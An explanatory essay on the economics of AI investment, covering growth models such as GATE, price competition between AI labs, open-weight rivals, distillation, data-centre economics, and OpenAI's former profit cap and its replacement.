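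Potlogea and Ho explain the investment by the value of the labor AI could replace. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner could be worth a great deal. But by default, the model's planner is certain that AI will eventually do every task, and no investor has that certainty. Epoch AI built optional settings to make the model more realistic. One makes the planner underrate the returns to research, as private firms that capture only part of the benefit would, but this barely changes the investment in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks cuts the investment to about 15% of world output, still some $16 trillion. A planner who gave full automation a 5% chance would presumably spend far less, but Potlogea and Ho don't report that case.

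With both settings on and displaced workers unable to change jobs, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho take this as a reason to doubt anyone who is sure explosive growth is impossible, though they also doubt anyone who is sure it will happen.

The model's developers don't believe its near-term figures. The default version has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Empiricrafting's podcast episode about the paper, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, singled out the same number. Ordinary growth in 2027 won't prove the model wrong, though, because the 23% depends on trillions of dollars of investment that the world didn't make.

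The gap in investment is harder to explain. Either companies are missing extremely profitable investments or the model leaves out something they can see. Potlogea and Ho suggest possible reasons, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and the small share of the benefits that AI firms can keep, but say they can't identify the main one.

Several of GATE's simplifications make its growth too fast. It treats software as able to do physical work without robots, and it leaves out the data that models need to learn from. Its set of tasks never changes, although earlier technologies created new jobs. But GATE also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow because AI can't speed up medicine or materials science. At the launch, Epoch AI (2025) advised against reading the results as precise predictions and described them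 as a picture of the main dynamics. According to the user guide, the results are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and the software can produce errors at some settings.

### Which models predict explosive growth

Economists use "explosive growth" in two senses. Potlogea and Ho mean output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. Theorists often mean a growth rate that keeps rising. If output doubled in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, it would become infinite within 40 years. Economists call that point a singularity, though in practice some physical limit would stop growth before then.

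Models in which AI does all the work of production give the fastest growth most reliably. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since revised) that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) separates work that growth depends on from work that it doesn't, and AI takes over all of the first kind. Output then grows in line with computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same job.

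*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is mostly about wages. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, summarises it as a set of scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. The outcome depends on whether automation advances faster than the supply of new capital for people to work with grows.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 why theory alone can't settle the question. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but bottlenecks may hold it back if people still have to do some of the work. Most of the later disagreement is about how likely full automation is and how soon it could come.

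Research matters because new ideas raise the productivity of everything else. GATE contains a standard formula for progress in software:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is how efficiently software uses computing power, R is research effort, θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling S then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−φ). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than φ and slows down if it is smaller.

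Epoch AI cites estimates of about 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for φ. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise the growth rate by about 6%. If λ were 0.3, growth would slowly fade. These estimates put software research close to the dividing line between accelerating and fading growth, though the estimate of λ comes mainly from a chess program. Research across the whole economy is much further from that line. In Jones and Tonetti's version, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing at 1%.

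In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which better software speeds up research on chips and other technology, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. The result depends heavily on fully automating software research, because a lab whose AI does 90% of the research still has to wait for people to do the rest.

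The best-known models with slow gains come from Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 model, and Christopher Tonetti. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to choose which calculation to run. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such steps. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees.

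Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, US growth rises from 2% a year now to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

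| Model | What AI automates | Result for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Production and research | Can explode if both are fully automatic; otherwise bottlenecks may limit it |
| Trammell and Korinek | All production | Dramatically faster |
| Restrepo | All work that growth depends on | As fast as computing power grows |
| GATE, default version | 30% of tasks, later all of them | Over 20% a year, later over 30% |
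| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% of other sectors | Singularity within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Tasks across the economy, at the computer industry's pace | Near 10% a year by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Tasks across the economy, at the historical pace | 2.5% a year by 2075 |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, up from their March draft. It still expects at least 30%, because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

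Jones and Tonetti's data are also weaker than their precise figures suggest. They measured how many tasks firms automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. On that measure, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950, and the slow case relies on this figure. If firms actually automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum falls to 0.1 points. The draft also estimates that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened without further automation, while Markus' Academy, which hosted a webinar on the work, summarises automation's contribution to past growth as about half.

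### Physical limits, slow adoption and human work

GATE caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, the most that chips of the present type could do with 1% of the energy the Earth radiates. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all existing AI hardware can do 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year. Capacity could therefore double every year for 29 years before reaching this physical limit.

Electricity is a much nearer limit. At Goldman's cost of $42 billion per gigawatt, $25 trillion would buy about 600 GW of data centres in a year, and running them would take more power than the United States uses on average. GATE's planner would get much less capacity, because some of the money goes to research and the extra cost of investing quickly uses up a lot of the rest. But the model has no separate limit on power supply, and Epoch AI lists this among the gaps that could change the timing substantially.

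Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. If AI's effect on growth resembles that of earlier information technology, the best share of output to invest in it by 2100 is 3–4%. If AI works like a new industrial revolution and doubles growth to about 4% a year, the best share is 5% under weak climate policy and 13% if the world limits warming to below 2°C. Under weak policy, climate costs cancel a fifth to a quarter of the economic gains. The model's planner maximises well-being over time, as GATE's does, but invests far less because AI adds far less to growth. GATE's $25 trillion therefore comes mainly from assuming full automation.

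Slow adoption weakens the explosive results more than physical limits do. In GATE, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is capable and worth the computing cost. Real firms have to rewrite procedures, satisfy regulators and check the results. In the earlier calculation, the 2.5-fold gain comes to 20% a year if firms adopt AI over five years and 2.3% a year if they take forty. AI agents that reorganise firms or start new ones could shorten the delay, but none of the models in the table includes this.

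People may also prefer that a person do some work even when a machine could do it equally well. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people are likely to do for decades include running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and helping a confused patient through the night. Some of these are hard for machines, but sports fans want to watch people, and better AI wouldn't change that.

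If such work made up 5% of tasks, and the people doing it did no more than before, total output could rise at most 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 100-fold at σ = 0.6. As machine-made goods got cheaper, customers would spend more of their income on human work. Because statisticians weight growth by spending, measured growth would slow towards the pace at which teachers and nurses improve, though people could still have far more of everything else. A small preference for human work therefore prevents permanent explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out several decades of very fast growth first.

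### Best for society, or profitable for an investor

GATE's planner counts every household's consumption equally and ignores who gets paid. The model contains no prices, wages, interest rates or profits. Its $25 trillion is what a benevolent world government might spend, and a company deciding whether to build a data centre would make a different calculation.

Suppose $25 trillion spent today would bring full automation forward by one year, and that the extra year is worth $50 trillion, the world's total yearly pay. At the planner's 5% discount rate, the spending is worthwhile if full automation would otherwise be no more than 14 years away. For an investor who wants 15% a year, the limit is five years, even if the investor collects the whole $50 trillion. If the investor kept only a tenth of the gain, or $5 trillion, the spending would lose money however soon full automation came. Fast growth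 would also push up interest rates, which would shorten both periods.

High spending in GATE also doesn't mean high returns, because the planner adds capacity until the benefit of the last dollar just covers its cost. If private companies spent the same amount, their last data centres would earn an ordinary return at best, even if the companies could charge customers the full value of the AI's work.

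Bottlenecks reduce what investors collect as well as what society gains. In the earlier example, where AI takes over 90% of tasks and does ten times as much of each, output rises 2.6-fold at σ = 0.3, but the automated work becomes so cheap that its share of all spending falls from 90% to 4%. Customers spend nearly 90% less on it, and the money goes to people doing the remaining tenth of tasks. At σ = 0.6, spending on the automated work rises to almost five times its starting level, but falls back to about three times if AI does 1,000 times as much of each task. More capable AI can therefore shrink the market for the work it does unless it also takes over new tasks.

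Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern over the long run. The share of income that goes to owners of capital rises to 100% if AI eventually does every task, but falls towards zero if 3% of tasks always need people. In the slow case, the two paths barely differ for 75 years, so which one occurs hardly matters for a server that lasts five years. In the fast case, the paths diverge before 2060.

Current investors need to know how much AI will add to output by about 2032, when most chips bought in 2026 and 2027 will have worn out. According to Coey, output in Jones and Tonetti's slow case is only about 4% above its old trend in 2040, a gain of about $1.3 trillion a year in today's US economy. This gain would come years after those chips had worn out, though the figure leaves out any part of the trend that comes from AI. If growth instead averaged 5% a year, roughly the pace of the fast case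 before 2030, output would be about 16% above a 2% trend after five years, a gain of around $5 trillion a year. Data-centre owners would need to collect 9–16% of that gain to meet Goldman's threshold.

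## How much of the gain AI investors could keep

Even if AI adds trillions of dollars a year to output, competition limits what its owners can collect, because customers won't pay much more than the next-best seller charges. The capture share is the part of a technology's total gain that its investors keep as profit. It can be close to zero even for a very useful technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that past innovators kept only a few per cent of the value of their inventions.

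### Two labs with equally good models

Suppose two labs with equally good models each spend $10 billion a year on training. Customers have a billion tasks a year for AI. Each task is worth $50 to the customer and costs a lab $5 in computing. If only one lab existed, it could charge almost $50 per task and make almost $35 billion a year after paying for computing and training.

If both labs charge $50 and split the customers, each makes $12.5 billion. But a lab that cuts its price to $49 wins every customer and makes $34 billion, so its rival has to follow. At $25, both labs just cover their training costs. Either could then make $9 billion by cutting to $24, and the training money is spent either way, so both have a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $5. Each lab then loses the whole $10 billion it spent on training. Customers gain $45 billion, so society is $25 billion better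 off after subtracting the labs' losses.

Real models differ in quality, so the better lab can charge more than its running cost. If its work is worth $50 a task and its rival's is worth $45, it can charge about $10, the $5 running cost plus the $5 of extra value. That earns it $5 billion a year above running costs, half of what it spent on training. As with the $100 server, making both models far more capable doesn't let the lab charge more if the gap in value stays the same. If the same tasks were worth $500 and $495, it could still charge only $10.

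A lab's profit depends on how much better it is than its nearest rival, and for how long. A lab that served every customer would do 250 million tasks in three months. If its rival caught up after that time, the lab's work would have to be worth $40 more per task than the rival's for it to recover $10 billion.

### Why prices have fallen

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running standard tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly three each year. An earlier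 study by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level of performance.

Falling prices don't hurt a lab whose costs fall just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues separated falling costs from shrinking margins by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. Prices for these models fell almost as fast as prices for closed ones. Better algorithms made AI about three times cheaper each year, a bigger effect than either cheaper hardware or thinner margins. So most of the price fall is poor evidence that competition has destroyed the labs' profits.

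Cheaper AI can reduce the industry's revenue if customers don't buy much more of it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one. At 1.1, a 10% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by about 12% and revenue by only 1%. The estimate comes from customers moving between companies that host the same model, so total use probably responds less to price.

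Labs have kept their revenue growing by selling better models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, although the price of matching 2023's best performance had fallen about a thousandfold. Customers moved to newer models instead of paying less for the same performance. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) likewise finds no steady decline in the prices of flagship models.

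But the price of a flagship model can collapse when a rival appears. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du attributes most of o1's price to market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. However, DeepSeek may not have been making a profit, so its price is weaker evidence about costs than Du suggests.

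### Free models a few months behind

Much of the pressure on the leading labs now comes from models that are free to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a closed model on public sale had reached each open model's score on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December.

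Mozilla estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, which means the closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Closed labs can charge extra for tasks too long for open models, but on shorter tasks they compete with models that are free apart from the cost of computing. Closed labs also lead in professional office work, where Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points above Kimi K3, the best open model of the summer. That lead corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

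Free Chinese models have attracted American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers, but both still pay for servers. A free model therefore takes away the 43 cents of each dollar that a lab would keep but leaves most of the 57 cents that go to the data centre's owner. Amazon and Nvidia both gain when models are free and computing isn't, which may be part of why Amazon released Ergo and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

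It is hard to tell how much revenue the labs have lost this way, because usage figures count tokens and open models cost far less per token. In 2025, open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability and had less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which works out to about 4% of spending. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there were open. If open models had 80% of the tokens at a tenth of the price, they would account for only 29% of spending. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so the labs' direct customers have probably switched less.

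The low prices of Chinese models may not last. Two committees of the US Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, concluded that the leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla counts as the first such increase for an open model. But a company that has already downloaded a model can usually keep running it, so old models limit what developers can charge for new ones.

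### Copying a rival's model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It pays the ordinary price for those answers and skips much of the research behind them. In the example with two labs, if the copier spent $1 billion instead of $10 billion and each company had half the customers, the copier would cover its costs at $7 a task, while the lab it copied would need to charge $25.

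The committees cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in bulk. The committees think much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. Du offers another explanation for cheap Chinese models. DeepSeek spent $5.4 million training its V3 model, while OpenAI spent $340 million on GPT-4.5, and Du attributes the difference to a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token.

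The two explanations can both be right, but they have different consequences for profit. If distillation is the main reason American labs have only a short lead, they could lengthen it by policing their accounts better or by selling their best models only to customers they trust. Those measures wouldn't work if the main reason is cheap design. Distillation also shortens a lead without removing it, because a copier is always behind the model it copies.

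### Scarce computing

In the price war between the two labs, each could serve all the customers. Suppose instead that each has enough computing for only 600 million of the billion tasks. If its rival undercuts it, a lab can still charge $50 each for the 400 million tasks its rival can't serve, and make $18 billion before training costs. Undercutting the rival in turn earns more than that only if the lab can sell 600 million tasks at a price above $35. Below $35, a lab does better by raising its price back to $50.

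| Tasks each lab can handle | Total capacity beyond what customers need | Lowest price worth cutting to | Yearly profit each lab can count on, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | none | $50 | $12.5bn |
| 600 million | 20% | $35 | $8bn |
| 800 million | 60% | $16 | –$1bn |
| 1 billion | 100% | $5 | –$10bn |

In this example the labs can overbuild and still recover their training costs, but only until total capacity is about 56% more than customers need. The table also assumes that a lab pays for computing only when it uses it. A lab with take-or-pay contracts, like some of Anthropic's, owes the money anyway, so it has a reason to sell idle capacity for even less than $5 a task.

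Computing capacity is currently scarce. 李 reports that Morgan Stanley expects the four biggest spenders' capacity to grow from about 36 GW in 2025 to about 144 GW in 2028, and thinks shortages of chips, land, power and workers will prevent them from building much faster. For the scarcity to last, demand for computing would have to more than quadruple in those three years. This could happen, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown more than fivefold in one year. Superintelligence would make it much more likely, because a system that could do any desk job would have more work than all the planned data centres could handle.

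Companies can also stop building. Five hyperscalers spent $1.1 trillion on capex in the past five years, and stock analysts expect them to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global, so most of the money is still unspent. If rents fell towards running costs, the owners would cancel projects, and the shortage would eventually return. This would help investors in future data centres more than owners of existing ones.

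When computing is scarce, labs that rent it pay more, as Anthropic did with its short-term contracts, and the extra profit goes to data centre owners or chipmakers.

### Whether a lead can compound

If AI takes over AI research, the lab with the best AI improves fastest, and its lead might grow until no rival can catch up. Like the single lab in the example, the winner would then sell the only superintelligence on the market, at a price close to the full value of its work or as high as governments allowed. This outcome would give AI investors the largest capture share, but investors in every other lab would lose their money.

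So far, open models have kept catching up with the leading closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A closed lab took the lead at the start of each era, and open models took about half as long to catch up as in the era before. Raschka's release-day lags show less of a trend, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

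The leading closed labs also keep changing places. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models that December had existed ten months earlier. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the wider market fell from 65% to 34% in three years. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, about the same as going from two equal companies to five. That market is still quite concentrated, with four companies holding 81%.

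This evidence cannot rule out a compounding lead, because it comes from years when people did most of the research. Measuring lags in days can also understate a growing advantage. If AI made research ten times faster, a rival three months behind would lack as much progress as now takes two and a half years, and could charge almost nothing for its model. The lags are also measured between publicly sold models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

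Epoch AI's estimates put software research close to the line between speeding up and fading out, so they don't settle which will happen. If progress fades, the leader slows first and its competitors catch up, even without distilling its models.

### Whether customers stay

A lab could also keep its profits if its customers found it inconvenient to leave. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of those using several gave over 90% of their work to one. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took business from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. Customers seem to switch models often but companies less often.

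Switching costs limit how much more a supplier can charge than its rivals. If moving to a rival would cost a firm $1 million in engineers' time, its current supplier can charge about $1 million more than the rival in total before the firm leaves. These costs vary by use. DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system but could switch away from most of the others.

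Developers in Mozilla's survey also put open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools and upkeep. Closed labs earn some of their premium by taking care of both. Better AI would probably weaken this advantage, since coding agents are good at rewriting a company's software to work with another model.

### Using superintelligence instead of selling it

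A lab could keep its best AI to itself and sell the work it does. Suppose a superintelligence can do a $500 design job with $5 of computing. If a rival has a similar system, selling access brings in little more than $5 a job. The lab would make more by selling finished designs, for nearly $500 each, to clients who would otherwise hire a person.

This works only while few others can do the same. Once a second lab, or anyone with a good open model, opens a rival design firm, the price of designs falls towards $5 too. The lab also needs things a superintelligence doesn't come with, such as factories, clinical trials and clients who trust it, and the people who provide them will want a share of the gain.

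A short lead could still be worth a lot if the lab used it to acquire a lasting asset. A patent on a new drug, for example, would keep earning money for years after rivals had caught up, if patent offices accepted inventions made by AI. The two-lab example leaves out this possibility, which may be the best reason to expect large profits from a lead of only a few months.

There is little evidence yet of labs holding models back for profit. Anthropic held back a model, Mythos Preview, because it thought the model too dangerous for general release. Keeping it private protected Anthropic's advantage only briefly. Five months later, according to the committees, an American lab reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Holding models back also costs money. Anthropic's revenue would have to roughly triple to cover its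 computing commitments, and if it kept a superintelligence private, it would have to earn that money from other businesses almost at once.

### Who earns the profit now

Most of the industry's profit now goes to chip makers. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, up from $36.0 billion a year earlier. It kept 67 cents of each dollar of sales after all operating costs.

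| | Quarterly revenue | Operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August–October 2026 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn profit | 67% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $0.6bn loss | –3% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10bn | at least $13.5bn loss | –135% |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion of free cash flow in a year, less than Nvidia's operating income in one quarter. The four companies still report large profits because most of the depreciation is yet to come.

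Nvidia's sales are also much larger than customers' spending on generative AI. The writer Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on it in the year to June 2026, according to Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. Nvidia sold about $140 billion of data-centre equipment in just two quarters of roughly the same period.

Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who covered chip stocks for 16 years, thinks chip makers can't keep thriving at the expense of every company above them in the chain. He said on the Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026 that before this boom, chip makers had always done well when their customers did well. He argues that the companies above them will buy fewer chips unless they start to make money.

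Covello described how three possible outcomes would affect share prices. If businesses begin to profit from AI, the gains spread along the chain and hyperscalers' shares do best. If hyperscalers trim their spending, they recover some cash and their shares again do better than the chip makers'. Chip makers' shares keep doing best only if nothing changes. Covello gave no date for these outcomes and has been early before. Two years earlier, Covello expected hyperscalers to cut their spending if their shares lagged the market, but they spent more when that happened.

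Part of the imbalance comes from timing. Nvidia takes its whole profit when it sells a chip, while the hyperscaler earns its profit over the years the chip is in use. In a fast build-out, this makes chip makers look like the only winners even if the data centres turn out well. Nvidia sells about $25 billion of Blackwell equipment per gigawatt, which at its present margin gives it about $17 billion of profit. What the hyperscaler makes on the same gigawatt over five years depends on the rent, using Goldman's costs as before:

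| Yearly rent per gigawatt | Hyperscaler's profit before tax, over five years | Nvidia's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $22.9bn (Morgan Stanley's estimate) | $77bn | $17bn |
| $22.9bn at first, falling by a quarter each year | $32bn | $17bn |
| $11.6bn (Goldman's threshold) | $20bn | $17bn |
| $7.6bn | nothing | $17bn |
| $5bn | $13bn loss | $17bn |

At current rents, the hyperscaler earns over four times as much as Nvidia. At Goldman's threshold, they earn about the same, although the hyperscaler has invested $42 billion and waited five years. Covello's argument is strongest if rents fall a long way, and nobody will know whether they will until more of the capacity has opened.

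Nvidia's share may already be shrinking slightly. It expects its gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75% to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Hyperscalers are moving to chips they design themselves, which lets them keep some of the profit they now pay Nvidia. Nvidia also carries more risk because its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter. The new total is more than three years of its production costs at the present pace, so a sudden drop in orders would hurt it badly.

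Customers seem to be roughly breaking even on AI. US firms spent $1,358 per employee on it in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion in total, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). The same method gives about $184 billion for 2025. Finance chiefs credited AI with raising revenue per worker by 0.4–0.8% that year, which would come to $130–260 billion across the whole economy. The firms' spending is well above Azhar's estimate, probably because they also counted older kinds of AI and their own staff.

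Businesses that use AI may not keep their gains for long either. George Lee, who runs Goldman's research institute and is more optimistic about AI than Covello, pointed out on the podcast that a firm's rivals will soon have the same tools, and competition could then force firms to pass the savings on to consumers. But a firm that doesn't adopt AI would be at a permanent disadvantage. AI companies can therefore keep charging businesses that make no extra profit from AI, as long as those businesses are afraid to stop using it.

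Lee agreed with Covello that the industry has a long way to go. Lee thinks taking over existing businesses' profits, one industry at a time, wouldn't repay the $7–8 trillion Goldman expects companies to spend, so AI would have to create new kinds of economic activity.

### Bain's $4.7 trillion

Bain's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) estimates how much profit AI could create and how much it could only move between firms, across 92 sectors of the world economy up to 2035. About $3.3 trillion would be new profit, with $1.1 trillion from doing existing work more cheaply and $2.2 trillion from new products. The other $1.3 trillion, more than a quarter of the total, would be existing profit that moves from slower firms to faster ones. (The parts add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.) That $1.3 trillion could enrich the winners and their AI suppliers, but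 it would not increase total business profits.

The sector group that contains the AI industry has $1.5 trillion at stake. The group covers chips, data centres, cloud services and AI models, along with phones, computers and the energy that runs them. Bain doesn't make clear whether its figures are yearly profits by 2035 or totals for the whole period. A yearly figure is more plausible, because $1.5 trillion over ten years is $150 billion a year, which is less than the $166 billion a year by which Nvidia's operating income alone has risen in the past twelve months.

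If the figure is yearly, it could just about repay the industry. A 15% return on the $5.9 trillion that Goldman expects six companies to invest from 2026 to 2030 is about $885 billion a year, and less as the equipment loses book value. That leaves about $600 billion of the figure for all the chip makers, AI labs, device makers and power companies in the group, and Nvidia already earns $310 billion a year.

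## Limits on investors' returns from contracts, taxes and law

Even a lab with no competitors might not be able to pass its profits on to investors. Its founding documents can limit what investors receive, a government can tax the profits, and a law can forbid the product. Most of these limits would cost investors little if AI stayed near its present level and a great deal if a company built superintelligence.

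### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2019) called the company "capped-profit". Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

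Suppose an early investor had paid $1 billion for a third of OpenAI. Ignoring later share sales, the cap would have had no effect until OpenAI was worth $300 billion and the stake $100 billion. If OpenAI reached $3 trillion, an uncapped third would be worth $1 trillion, but the investor would get $100 billion and the nonprofit the other $900 billion.

Money growing at 15% a year takes 33 years to multiply by 100, so the 100-fold cap would have pushed the investor's return below 15% a year only if the payout came later than that. A fivefold cap would do so after about twelve years. The 100-fold cap also suited the small sums of 2019. Applied to the $1.73 trillion that Goldman expects six companies to spend on data centres in 2026 and 2027, it would allow payouts of $173 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

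OpenAI also warned investors in its operating company that they might never see a profit. It advised them in the agreement to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", a line quoted on a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It also said nobody could be sure how much money would matter after AGI. If AI made most goods almost free, an extra billion dollars would be of little use to its owner. But if machines did all the essential work, nearly all income would go to owners of capital, so early investments would matter more than ever.

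### What replaced the cap

In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the profit cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many strong AGI companies. In other words, competition would now hold profits down. He also gave a more practical reason, that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars.

The change took effect on 28 October 2025. Every shareholder now owns ordinary stock with no cap on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

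The OpenAI Foundation accepted a much smaller share of the company's value if OpenAI is extremely successful, in return for a larger share if its success is more ordinary. OpenAI hasn't published every investor's cap, but suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received only the company's value above $1 trillion, so its new 26% stake leaves it better off only if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. At a value of $10 trillion, the new terms reduce the nonprofit's share from $9 trillion to $2.6 trillion and raise everyone else's from $1 trillion to $7.4 trillion.

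The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would reduce other shareholders' returns only if they had by then earned over 16% a year.

Under the 2025 deal, Microsoft also gained the right to sell OpenAI's AGI through 2032. Its 2019 partnership had made it OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported, so that arrangement did not cover AGI. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the new right as a significant concession by the nonprofit.

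The OpenAI Foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time. It also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before they let the restructuring go ahead. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Directors who may put profit second

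Anthropic's shares have no cap on returns, but its directors have more freedom than most to pass up profit because it is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is. Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

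The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's 2022 offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, could weigh things other than price, so Anthropic's directors could delay a profitable model because they thought it dangerous. Shareholders who thought the directors had ignored their interests could sue, but Delaware courts defer to any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it.

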